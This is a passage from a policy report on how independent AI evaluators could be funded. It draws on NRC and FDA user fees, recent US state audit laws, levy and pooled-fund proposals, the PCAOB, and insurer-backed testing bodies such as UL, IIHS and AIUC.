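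The ADVANCE Act of 2024 discounted the NRC's hourly fee for companies developing advanced reactors, which use new designs. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) set the discounted rate at $148 from October 2025, and it has since risen to $154. The rate excludes overheads, and taxpayers cover the difference, about $19 million in 2026.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing ones running within a year. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) also called for fixed caps on hourly fees to enforce the deadlines. The Commission has left the deadlines to a later rule, but the caps took effect on 1 October 2026. A company with no earlier approvals now pays at most $30.1 million in hourly fees to apply for a combined licence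 to build and operate a reactor, or $14.6 million for an advanced reactor. The Commission can set a lower cap for a simpler application, and can raise a cap only if the applicant causes a delay.

### Davis-Besse and the charge of capture

Critics of fee funding worry about capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it oversees. An agency funded by fees may protect the companies that pay them, and it may shrink when their plants close. Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2021 that the Commission's budget had fallen by more than 30% since the mid-2010s, and its staff by 25%, because plants had closed and fewer companies were applying for licences. Commission employees who expect closures to lead to job losses at the agency have some reason to keep plants open.

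The best-known case is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In August 2001 the Commission was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of some reactors, and asked owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect the nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to run it until the end of March. It argued that an early shutdown could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. In November the Commission's staff drafted an order to close the plant, but about a week later they agreed to let it run until 16 February.

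In March 2002 the inspection showed that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's six-inch steel lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

The Commission's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant.

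The five commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the agency's experts had unanimously judged a short delay safe and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. The staff hadn't known about the corrosion. He conceded that they should have recorded their reasons sooner. NRC (2004) later added that FirstEnergy had given it information that didn't match what its own review team found, and that accurate information might have exposed the damage a few months earlier.

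Meserve's defence is reasonable about the cracks, but the delay also postponed the inspection that revealed a much worse problem. Inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but failed to recognise their importance.

The anti-nuclear group NIRS blamed a management culture that put the concerns of FirstEnergy's executives first. Even if that is right, fees were not necessarily the cause. One of the inspector general's five findings concerns FirstEnergy's costs, but none mentions the Commission's income. A reactor owes its annual fee even while it is shut for an inspection, so closing Davis-Besse seven weeks earlier would not have reduced the fee. The Commission had also been inspecting the plant less than others because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer, whereas an agency trying to collect more in fees would have sent more inspectors.

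Closing the plant for good would also have made little difference to the Commission's income. At today's rates, the Commission would lose an annual fee of $5,554,000, less than 0.6% of its budget, and the other 94 reactors would each pay about $59,000 more to replace it. The amount one company could take away after a bad finding, which is *V* in the simple model of an evaluator's incentives, is therefore close to zero.

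The inspector general pointed to a more likely influence, the Commission's official goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" on companies. An agency funded entirely by taxes could have adopted the same goal.

Fees could still cause trouble if many plants closed. With today's budget, the annual fee would pass its legal limit once 15 of the 95 reactors had shut. Congress would then have to cut the Commission's spending or use more tax money, and the remaining owners would have a strong interest in cuts. Many owners run several reactors, so there are fewer payers to organise than there are reactors.

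### The complaint that hourly billing rewards delay

Trump made nearly the opposite criticism in his order, complaining that the Commission bills applicants by the hour, "with prolonged timelines that maximize fees". On this view, the agency is too hard on the companies that pay it.

A slow review costs the applicant more, but it doesn't increase the Commission's budget for the year, because Congress has already fixed the total and annual fees fall to compensate. Slow reviews might help the Commission justify a bigger budget request in later years, and managers may worry less about wasted hours when an applicant is paying for them. Both effects are plausible but weaker than the order implies.

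Gilbert and colleagues make a better case that hourly fees burden newcomers. A start-up has to pay them years before it can sell any electricity, and nobody can tell it in advance what the total will be. The first company with a new kind of reactor also pays for the Commission's staff to learn about it, and later applicants pay less for that learning. The reactor company NuScale paid at least as much to have one design approved as an operating plant pays in annual fees over 10 to 15 years.

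Billing by the hour also makes it hard for the Commission to hire and train people for a new technology before a company applies, because until then it has no applicant to charge. Gilbert and colleagues wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, but they acknowledge that broader economic problems explain why companies built so few.

The new caps make costs more predictable, but some commenters on the proposal warned that they would lead staff to avoid work that might take a review over its cap, and that applicants could drag out their replies. The Commission disagrees and expects the caps to make staff look for the most important safety issues early. Some supporters of nuclear power also have doubts about the caps. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) favours fee reform but has legal and policy concerns about them, while the Breakthrough Institute's *NRC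 Fee Reform Should Improve Performance, Not Impose Rigid Caps* argues that they don't fit the way licensing works.

If a review exceeds its cap through no fault of the applicant, the Commission has promised to finish the work without charging the extra cost to any company, so taxpayers would presumably pay. The overrun wouldn't directly reduce the Commission's budget, because the fees go to the Treasury, but managers would have to explain it and could feel pressure to stop asking questions.

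The Commission can also waive fees. On 2 December 2026, in NRC's *Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request* (2026), its chief financial officer agreed to waive the fees for reviewing TerraPower's application to operate a reactor in Wyoming. TerraPower expects to be the first to apply under new licensing rules, and the Commission will use the review to improve its guidance. The Commission normally caps fees for an advanced reactor's operating licence at $10.7 million, so the waiver could be worth roughly that much.

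The waiver addresses Gilbert and colleagues' complaint that pioneers pay for lessons that benefit everyone else. But a company asked its regulator for a favour worth millions of dollars while planning to submit a reactor for the regulator's approval. The company now has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, which is less worrying than the reverse. A published rule that gave the same waiver to every first applicant would be fairer to competitors.

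### How much is due to politics

The Commission began working faster before the caps took effect. It approved construction of TerraPower's plant in March 2026, after 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that the Commission also renewed the Robinson plant's licence in less than a year. The Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, credited the ADVANCE Act with laying the foundation for its recent work and Trump's order with speeding it up. If hourly billing had been the main cause of slow reviews, they should have stayed slow until the billing changed. Advanced reactors got their lower rate in October 2025, but that rate did not apply to Robinson, which is an ordinary plant.

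Fees also gave the Commission little protection from the government. Trump ordered it to cut staff and to weigh the economic benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In 2026 the Commission budgeted for 121 fewer full-time positions in direct regulatory work, even though companies would have paid for most of that work. The cut was mainly due to staff accepting a government-wide resignation offer. Having fewer staff helped raise the hourly rate, because fewer working hours had to cover nearly the same overheads. A government shutdown also reduced the Commission's hourly billing. Fee funding that still passes through Congress would leave an AI regulator as exposed to shutdowns as CAISI is.

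The Commission is rewriting 47 regulations. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked whether the changes could weaken safety. They also asked which inspections the Commission had postponed to make time for the work, and how much of the cost would fall on fee payers, including hospitals that use radioactive materials. If companies are paying for a rewrite that a president ordered, their fees have not made the agency answer to them instead of the president.

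The evidence suggests that fees explain the burden on newcomers and the difficulty of preparing for new technology. Politics seems to matter more than fees for how strict the Commission is and how quickly it works. This judgement is based on one agency, and there is no similar American nuclear regulator funded by taxes to compare it with.

### Drug fees that came with deadlines

Congress set different terms for drug companies in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and the FDA commits to review times it negotiates with the industry. The fee doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence. But Congress has to renew the law every five years, which gives companies a regular chance to bargain over how the agency works.

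Congress also lets the FDA collect the fees only if taxpayer funding for the agency stays above a set level. That makes it harder for a government to replace its own money with companies' money. Gilbert and colleagues consider this mix of funding a success and recommend it as a model for nuclear licensing.

The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than drugs it approved at other times to run into serious safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a strong new warning. A likely explanation is that reviewers running out of time approved drugs despite doubts they would otherwise have investigated.

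FDA staff disputed the study's data and got a different result using the agency's own records, while the researchers stood by their main finding. The study also wasn't an experiment, and difficult drugs may both take reviewers up to the deadline and be more likely to cause harm later. It is therefore suggestive evidence against tight deadlines but weak evidence about fees, since a government could set the same deadlines for an agency funded by taxes.

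### What would matter for AI

A fee-funded AI regulator would depend on far fewer companies than the NRC does, and that matters more than the size of the fee. Britain's AI Security Institute costs about $80 million a year. If seven developers split the cost of a similar American body equally, each would pay $11.4 million, which is about twice a reactor's annual fee but a small expense for a company like Anthropic.

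| | Nuclear reactors | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number sharing the cost | 95 | 7 |
| Annual fee | $5.55 million | $11.4 million |
| Fee for the others if one leaves | $5.61 million | $13.3 million |
| Increase | 1% | 17% |

If a developer merged with a rival, stopped training frontier models or moved abroad, the regulator would have to raise the other developers' fees sharply or cut its own spending. An official might then hesitate to be strict with a developer that was threatening to leave. Congress could remove most of that pressure by promising to replace the lost fees with tax money for a few years. Charging by revenue or computing power, instead of charging every developer the same fee, would lower the fees of smaller developers but make the regulator depend even more on the largest one.

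Someone other than the payers should set the total budget. Congress does this for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the budget of the fee-funded body that oversees company auditors. Seven wealthy companies could still lobby whoever set the total, but they couldn't punish a harsh report by refusing to pay for the next one.

Most of the money for AI evaluation should come from annual fees, because evaluators have to write tests and train staff before a new model arrives, and hourly billing would pay them only afterwards. Hourly fees make sense for work that depends on how many models a developer releases, such as running the tests and checking safeguards. But they would give developers a reason to resist extra tests, so the regulator should decide when a test is finished.

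A cap on those fees, like a time limit on test runs, could keep testers from finding out what a model can do. If Congress wanted a cap to protect small developers, it could let the regulator continue testing at taxpayers' expense after a developer reaches the cap.

Deadlines are the hardest part to copy. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until it has finished its review, and no company can run a reactor without a licence. American AI developers don't currently need a licence to release a model, so charging them a fee would not by itself make them wait for test results. If the regulator had only two weeks, it could publish a list of the tests it hadn't finished. Customers would know what was missing, and the testers would have less reason to settle a doubtful result to meet the deadline.

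## Compulsory audits and proposals for a levy or pooled fund

American lawmakers have so far favoured private auditors over a fee-funded regulator. One state will soon require developers to hire an auditor, two others have voluntary schemes, and there is a bill in Congress. All of them let the developer choose the auditor. Several researchers propose instead that developers pay into a fund and that somebody else choose and pay the evaluators.

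### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had frontier AI safety laws, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for the same requirement in both earlier laws and failed.

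The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, they must each hire an outside auditor every year. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a "financial interest" in the other.

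The audit is narrower than a dangerous capability assessment. Each developer writes its own safety framework, which describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The auditor checks whether the developer followed that framework and the Act's reporting rules. The auditor could do this without testing a model itself, though it might find that the developer had skipped a promised test.

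Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer can make them read on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. In the simple model of an evaluator's incentives, signing raises *L*, the signer's loss from being caught.

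The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture could audit Anthropic while reselling Anthropic's models if the phrase means only shares and loans, but not if it includes large commercial contracts.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. Bad publicity would probably worry these companies more than the penalty.

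Illinois has a small compulsory levy on large developers. The state's emergency management agency will estimate the cost of administering the Act and charge each large developer a "pro rata share", plus any shortfall from earlier years. The levy covers only the state's own costs, although the legislature could also have used it to pay for the audits.

### Connecticut, California and Congress

In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law setting up a pilot scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems. The state can approve up to five, and no company has to use one. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes gets "evidentiary support" in civil cases, meaning it can cite the result if somebody sues it. That makes a favourable report more valuable and gives companies more reason to look for a lenient IVO. A single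 lenient IVO would be enough for a company's purposes, although the cap of five limits its choice.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to the state's record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues also say it passed, but LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says it failed. LawAI appears to describe an early draft, under which courts would have presumed that a developer with certified models had taken reasonable care. The legislature removed that presumption before passing the bill.

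The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires a state agency to write criteria for IVOs by January 2028. An IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report any changes in its funding sources that bear on its independence. No company has to hire an IVO, and an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case.

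Governor Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), starting in 2029 only registered auditors will be able to sell audits of compliance with state AI law. They must not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, which would rule out job talks like those one METR evaluator reportedly had with Anthropic in November. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the independence rules under certain conditions.

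Auditors' registration fees will go into a fund for running the registry. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors had to cover all of that, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which a small non-profit could hardly afford. With 200 auditors, each would pay a tenth as much. The law covers many kinds of AI system, so 200 auditors is possible.

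In Congress, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require yearly audits of large developers and ongoing assessment of "very large" ones by a licensed IVO. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists the thresholds for "very large" developers as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each of these developers would have to "retain" its IVO, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and LawAI expects developers to choose and pay their IVOs.

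| Law or bill | Who must have an audit | Who chooses the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developer | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Company that wants one | Pilot |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Company that wants one | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large and very large developers | Developer | Introduced July 2026 |

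### What compulsion changes

Illinois and California both forbid payment by results, but neither protects an auditor from losing the client. Suppose an Illinois audit costs $1 million a year and a developer usually keeps its auditor for five years (both figures are invented). In the first year, the auditor can expect another $4 million in later fees. If a harsh report cuts the chance of keeping the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor an average of $1.2 million.

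Making audits compulsory helps in one way, because a developer that dislikes its auditor has to find a replacement, whereas today it can stop having audits. A careful replacement would ask why the last auditor left. But the law also creates business for new firms, and Illinois doesn't license auditors. It requires only "demonstrated competence" and access to people with technical expertise.

A licence that the auditor could lose would raise *L*. However, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would lower *L*, because a merely careless auditor would not have to pay damages, but it might still attract small evaluators that couldn't survive a lawsuit.

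Illinois could reduce the pressure on auditors without creating a fund. It could require developers to appoint an auditor for a fixed five years and let them dismiss it only with the attorney general's consent. The auditor would then have little to fear until its term was nearly over, though the developer could still pick a lenient one at the start.

### A compulsory fund with a separate administrator

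Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice away from developers. All four work with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in more funding for this work, but their design is the most detailed so far.

The proposal begins with a law that makes companies pay in advance. Its rationale is that developers should bear the cost because they profit from the risk and know more about it than anyone else. The fee would depend on the expected amount of work, based on factors such as how many families of models a company has, how much it changes them and how complex the tests are. Smaller companies would pay less, as smaller clothing brands do under the International Accord, an agreement on safety in garment factories. The law would also set rules for unpaid fees, refunds and insolvency.

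One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a fund administrator would collect and spend the money. The administrator would operate under the first body but have its own governance, which would exclude companies and evaluators. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees, and an outside accountant would audit the fund every year.

To win work, an evaluator would submit a plan covering the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needed. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a different one.

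The administrator would pay at milestones, whatever the verdict, once it knew that certified staff had done the work and had followed the plan or justified any changes. It wouldn't receive the findings. This goes further than a ban on payment by results, because a payer that doesn't know the result can't reward or punish it.

The separation can't be complete, though. The committee would consider earlier quality reviews when it assigned work, and whoever ran those reviews would have read the findings. The committee might also know from the news that an evaluator had a reputation for alarming reports. Retaliation would still be much harder than it is when a developer can decline to renew a contract.

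Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and retesting models after a fix. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that work. In Gujarat, repeat measurements helped make auditors more honest, so a fund that assigned evaluators but didn't pay for rechecks would leave out an important part of what worked there.

The plan's main weakness is how many institutions it needs. Besides the oversight body and the administrator, Kalkar and colleagues want bodies to certify individual evaluators, check the quality of the tests and settle disputes over access. They acknowledge that many of these don't exist. Congress could start with the fund and a committee and add the others later, which fits their advice to phase in requirements as the science improves.

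### Two voluntary alternatives

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and help pay for new firms to enter the field. Industry fees would fund it, but companies could choose whether to join. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under government oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. The same decisions would presumably leave a federal clearinghouse open to political pressure.

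Opt-in fees are easier to get through Congress than a tax, but the developers with the most to hide have the best reason to stay out. If two of seven developers declined to join, the other five would each have to pay 40% more to keep the budget the same. Lawmakers could offer developers something for joining, such as Connecticut's help in court or preference for government contracts. Members could still threaten to leave if an auditor was too strict, so the clearinghouse would have its own reason to keep them happy.

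Developers would also choose whether to join the fund that Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They suggest that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would rotate between developers after a set period.

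Capital spending is an awkward basis for a charge. A developer that rents its computers has little capital spending, while the cloud company it rents from has a great deal. The cloud company also uses its data centres for many other customers, so it could dispute how much of the cost counted as AI spending.

| | Kalkar and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Koivula and Tlaie |
|---|---|---|---|
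| Do developers have to pay? | Yes | No | No |
| Basis of the charge | Expected work, on a sliding scale | Industry fee | 0.05% of AI capital spending |
| Who assigns evaluators | Committee of the fund | Federal clearinghouse | Fund |

### The audit regulator that companies already fund

Supporters of a levy often point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the accountants who audit American public companies. Congress created the board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and, as Koivula and Tlaie recount, ignored signs of fraud. The act also barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

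Public companies and broker-dealers have to pay the PCAOB an "accounting support fee", and it can take legal action against those that don't. The board is a non-profit, so it holds the money itself, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. The PCAOB uses the money to supervise auditors, partly by inspecting samples of their work, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

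The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting a compulsory fee, but not for having a fund choose and pay the evaluators. In the simple model, its inspections raise *q*, the chance of discovery, but do not change *d*, the loss of future business after a bad report. A high enough *q* can by itself make honesty more profitable than dishonesty, so this kind of supervision could be enough in some cases.

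Repeating a sample of assessments would also be much cheaper than funding all of them. Suppose seven developers each release four models a year and an assessment costs $900,000. All 28 assessments would cost about $25 million, while repeating one in five would cost about $5 million. Developers might accept a $5 million levy more readily, especially if they could still choose their own evaluators. However, inspections would do little about easy tests, or about developers choosing evaluators whose honest methods suit them.

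Kalkar and colleagues would stop IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A rule like this would disqualify some existing evaluators. Accenture's business with Anthropic is mostly of other kinds, so the rule would also need to cover resale and joint products to apply to Accenture.

### Pools that companies joined voluntarily

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, already has a pooled fund called the AI Safety Fund. Developers and philanthropists contribute to it, and an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding it to pay for assessments. An outside manager is especially important when the companies being tested control the association behind the fund. Even with an outside manager, any company could refuse to contribute further.

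Meta has gone further to protect the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its decisions to remove or keep posts. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, or about $22 million a year, Kalkar and colleagues report. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone can end one. An evaluator with the same arrangement could criticise its funder without risking that year's salaries.

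Meta can't take the money back, but it can decide whether to add more, and it topped up the trust in May 2026. The board's members may worry more about upsetting Meta as the money runs down. A trust could reduce that pressure by requiring the funder to decide whether to add money at least two years before the existing money runs out. The $130 million would have covered METR's 2025 spending for almost 16 years, so one developer could easily afford such a trust for an evaluator.

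The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded jointly by voluntary contributions from vehicle makers and tax money from the Environmental Protection Agency. This makes it hard for either sponsor to accuse the institute of working for the other. Two expert committees, one for research and one for review, work independently of the sponsors and of each other. A similar body for AI could suit long scientific projects, such as laboratory trials, but it couldn't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

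### What 0.1% of revenue would buy

The writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion in July 2026. At that level, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year from those two companies alone. That is more than Britain's AI Security Institute spends, ten times CAISI's 2026 budget and about half of what Anthropic expects to invest each year through its partnership with Accenture.

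The table shows one way to spend it, using the report's earlier costs and an invented number of embedded staff.

| Use | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 28 assessments at $900,000 each | $25 million |
| Repeating one in five of them | $5 million |
| Two laboratory trials like the one in Boston | $4 million |
| Ten embedded evaluators at each of seven developers | $21 million |
| New tests, training, reporting and administration | $45 million |
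| Total | $100 million |

The basic assessments, rechecks and trials would need only about a third of the money. The supply of skilled people would probably run out before the money did. At $300,000 per person-year, $100 million would pay for about 330 people, perhaps as many as worked in the whole field outside the developers at the end of 2025. If the levy started at the full rate, much of the money could go to higher salaries for people already in the field. Starting at 0.03% and raising the rate over several years would give evaluators time to train new staff.

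Revenue is easier to measure than capital spending, but some companies could avoid a levy on AI revenue more easily than others. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from AI, whereas Google and Microsoft sell many other things and could attribute sales to products the levy doesn't cover. A levy on total revenue would prevent this, but it would make Google and Microsoft pay for AI testing out of revenue from advertising and office software. Computing power used for training could be a fairer basis, and Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already use it to define frontier models.

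### Objections to a levy

Like a fee-funded regulator, a fund would depend on very few payers. If OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied half the money and one of them failed or stopped training frontier models, the fund would lose half its income. A reserve would help cover the loss. To build a reserve of $100 million, a full year's spending, over five years, the fund would need an extra $20 million a year, which would raise the rate from 0.1% to 0.12%. The rate could then fall again.

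Developers would also lobby over the rate. Halving it would save OpenAI and Anthropic $50 million a year between them, so they could spend several million on lobbying and still save money. Such lobbying is less harmful than pressure on a single evaluator, because a lower rate doesn't reward an evaluator for writing a mild report. But developers might well respond to an unwelcome report by arguing that the levy is too high. Writing the rate into law would make it harder to cut than a budget that officials set each year.

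The government could also restrict the fund's spending. California can spend its auditors' registration fees only after the legislature votes to release them, much as Congress decides how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can spend. A fund with that rule could have plenty of money and still be unable to pay evaluators during a budget dispute. A non-profit that collects and holds its own fees, like the PCAOB, is better protected.

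Perhaps the most serious objection is that the fund would become the only large buyer of evaluations. An evaluator that falls out with one developer today can look for work with another, but if every assessment went through one committee, a dispute with that committee might force the evaluator to close. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators already risk becoming an ideological "monoculture", and a committee drawn from the same circles could increase that risk by funding only the methods it knew.

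The committee would at least have no product to sell, so it would have less reason than a developer to prefer mild results. Kalkar and colleagues' plan also includes rotation and grants for new evaluators, which would help. The best protection would be to let donors and governments keep paying for evaluations outside the fund, and to give those evaluators the same access to models. Developers might resist that because they would already have paid the levy.

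Assignment could be too slow for frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading developers release a new model about every two months. A competition for each model, with written plans, security checks and time for objections, could easily take that long. Congress told the SEC to study the idea of a board to assign bond raters, but the SEC never set one up, and rating a bond is less urgent than testing a model before release.

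The committee could avoid most of the delay by assigning an evaluator to a developer for two or three years, before anyone knew which models it would test. The evaluator's staff could pass the security checks and learn the developer's systems in advance. Kalkar and colleagues' detailed plan for each test would still be useful, but the committee would need to approve it within days. Assignments that long would make rotation and repeat tests more important.

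A levy can reach foreign developers if it applies where they sell their models and not only where they train them. Illinois's fee works this way, covering any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. A Chinese developer above the revenue threshold that sold access to its model in Illinois would owe the fee on the same terms as OpenAI. A developer also seems unlikely to move abroad to avoid paying 0.1% of its revenue, since it would still owe the money on its American sales.

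Developers of open-weight models are harder to charge. A company could publish a model from abroad, earn nothing in America and owe nothing, while American businesses used it freely. The fund should still be able to test such models, and it wouldn't need the company's permission to download them. American developers would then pay to test their competitors' models, but the token bills would be small because the same tests cost about a hundredth as much on Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 as on GPT-6 Astra.

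If several countries adopted a levy, developers would object to paying for the same test more than once. An Illinois rule could serve as a model. Once the state has approved a federal law with audit requirements at least as strict as its own, a developer can comply with that law instead. Countries could accept each other's assessments and let developers deduct what they have already paid elsewhere, provided each country trusted how the others chose their evaluators.

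## Testing paid for by insurers: from Underwriters Laboratories to AI liability cover

A pooled fund can make evaluators independent of developers, but the fund loses nothing if an evaluator is wrong. If an insurer covers a company it believes to be safe and the company then causes an accident, the insurer has to pay the claim, so it has a reason to pay for accurate tests.

Suppose an insurer sells each of its clients $10 million of cover. In any year, a safe client has a 1% chance of losing the full amount and a risky one has a 5% chance. Claims average $100,000 a year for the safe client and $500,000 for the risky one. If a tester wrongly passes a risky client, the insurer charges that client about $400,000 a year too little. Lenient testing saves the client money at the insurer's expense, so it matters whether the client or the insurer hires the tester.

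In the simple model of an evaluator's incentives, hiding a fault is risky only if somebody might discover it. An insurer that overlooks a fault can lose money even if nobody rechecks its work, because it has to pay if the fault causes an accident. This incentive works best when accidents are fairly common and the insurer can afford to pay for them.

### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893 William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the World's Fair in Chicago. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* recounts that two regional organisations of fire insurers then gave him "modest support" to open a laboratory above a fire patrol station. With two employees and $350 of equipment, he ran his first test on 24 March 1894. The laboratory incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

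The insurers probably helped UL more by requiring its mark than by giving it money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable, and how lawmakers later wrote it into law. A manufacturer that failed UL's tests therefore couldn't easily do without the mark.

By the late 1990s, manufacturers had taken over paying for UL's tests. UL was then a non-profit supported by fees from the companies whose products it tested, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. It had sales of $351.5 million in 1997, and more than 14 billion UL marks appeared on new products the following year, which works out to roughly 2.5 cents of sales per mark.

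UL then had the same conflict of interest as an evaluator paid by a developer, yet its mark remained widely trusted. LawAI argues that customers kept it honest, because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt. Other differences from AI seem at least as important. UL served so many manufacturers that few could have threatened its income by leaving. It tested against more than 600 written standards, which left less room for lenient judgments. Appliance fires also leave evidence, and with billions of marked products in use, careless testing would soon be noticed.

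Manufacturers can shop around because the federal workplace safety agency approves several competing laboratories, but each laboratory must meet a minimum standard to be approved.

Frontier AI has only a few developers, no settled tests and no certification mark that a model needs before release. A model may also harm outsiders, such as a company that never used it, and the developer's customers may not care enough about that risk to demand better tests. LawAI concludes from UL's history that testers should answer to insurers, as UL did when it was building its reputation. The history fits that conclusion, but UL's later decades suggest that insurers' money may matter more for starting such a laboratory than for keeping it honest.

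### The crash test institute

Car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) since its founding in 1959, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The institute crashes cars, publishes ratings, and has lobbied for compulsory airbags. Because insurers fund it, a carmaker can't reward it for a good rating by hiring it again.

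The institute also avoids the problem that held back investor-paid bond ratings, where too few investors would pay for information that others could use for free. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay for a large share of crashes and save money if cars become safer. A post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) makes the same point about fire. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves on every house.

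Deaths per mile driven in America fell by 90% over the 20th century. Trout and colleagues say insurers contributed, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety existed for only the century's last four decades, and better roads and medical care also saved lives.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to set up a similar body to study the risks of AI agents. Like other outside evaluators, this body would need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas anyone can buy a car and crash-test it.

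### AIUC and its standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements and applies to particular agents, such as a customer service bot, but does not assess everything a frontier model can do.

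*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in a company's safeguards and help fix them. They then test the agent for problems such as false statements, leaked data and "prompt injection", in which hidden instructions hijack the agent. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the audit is annual.

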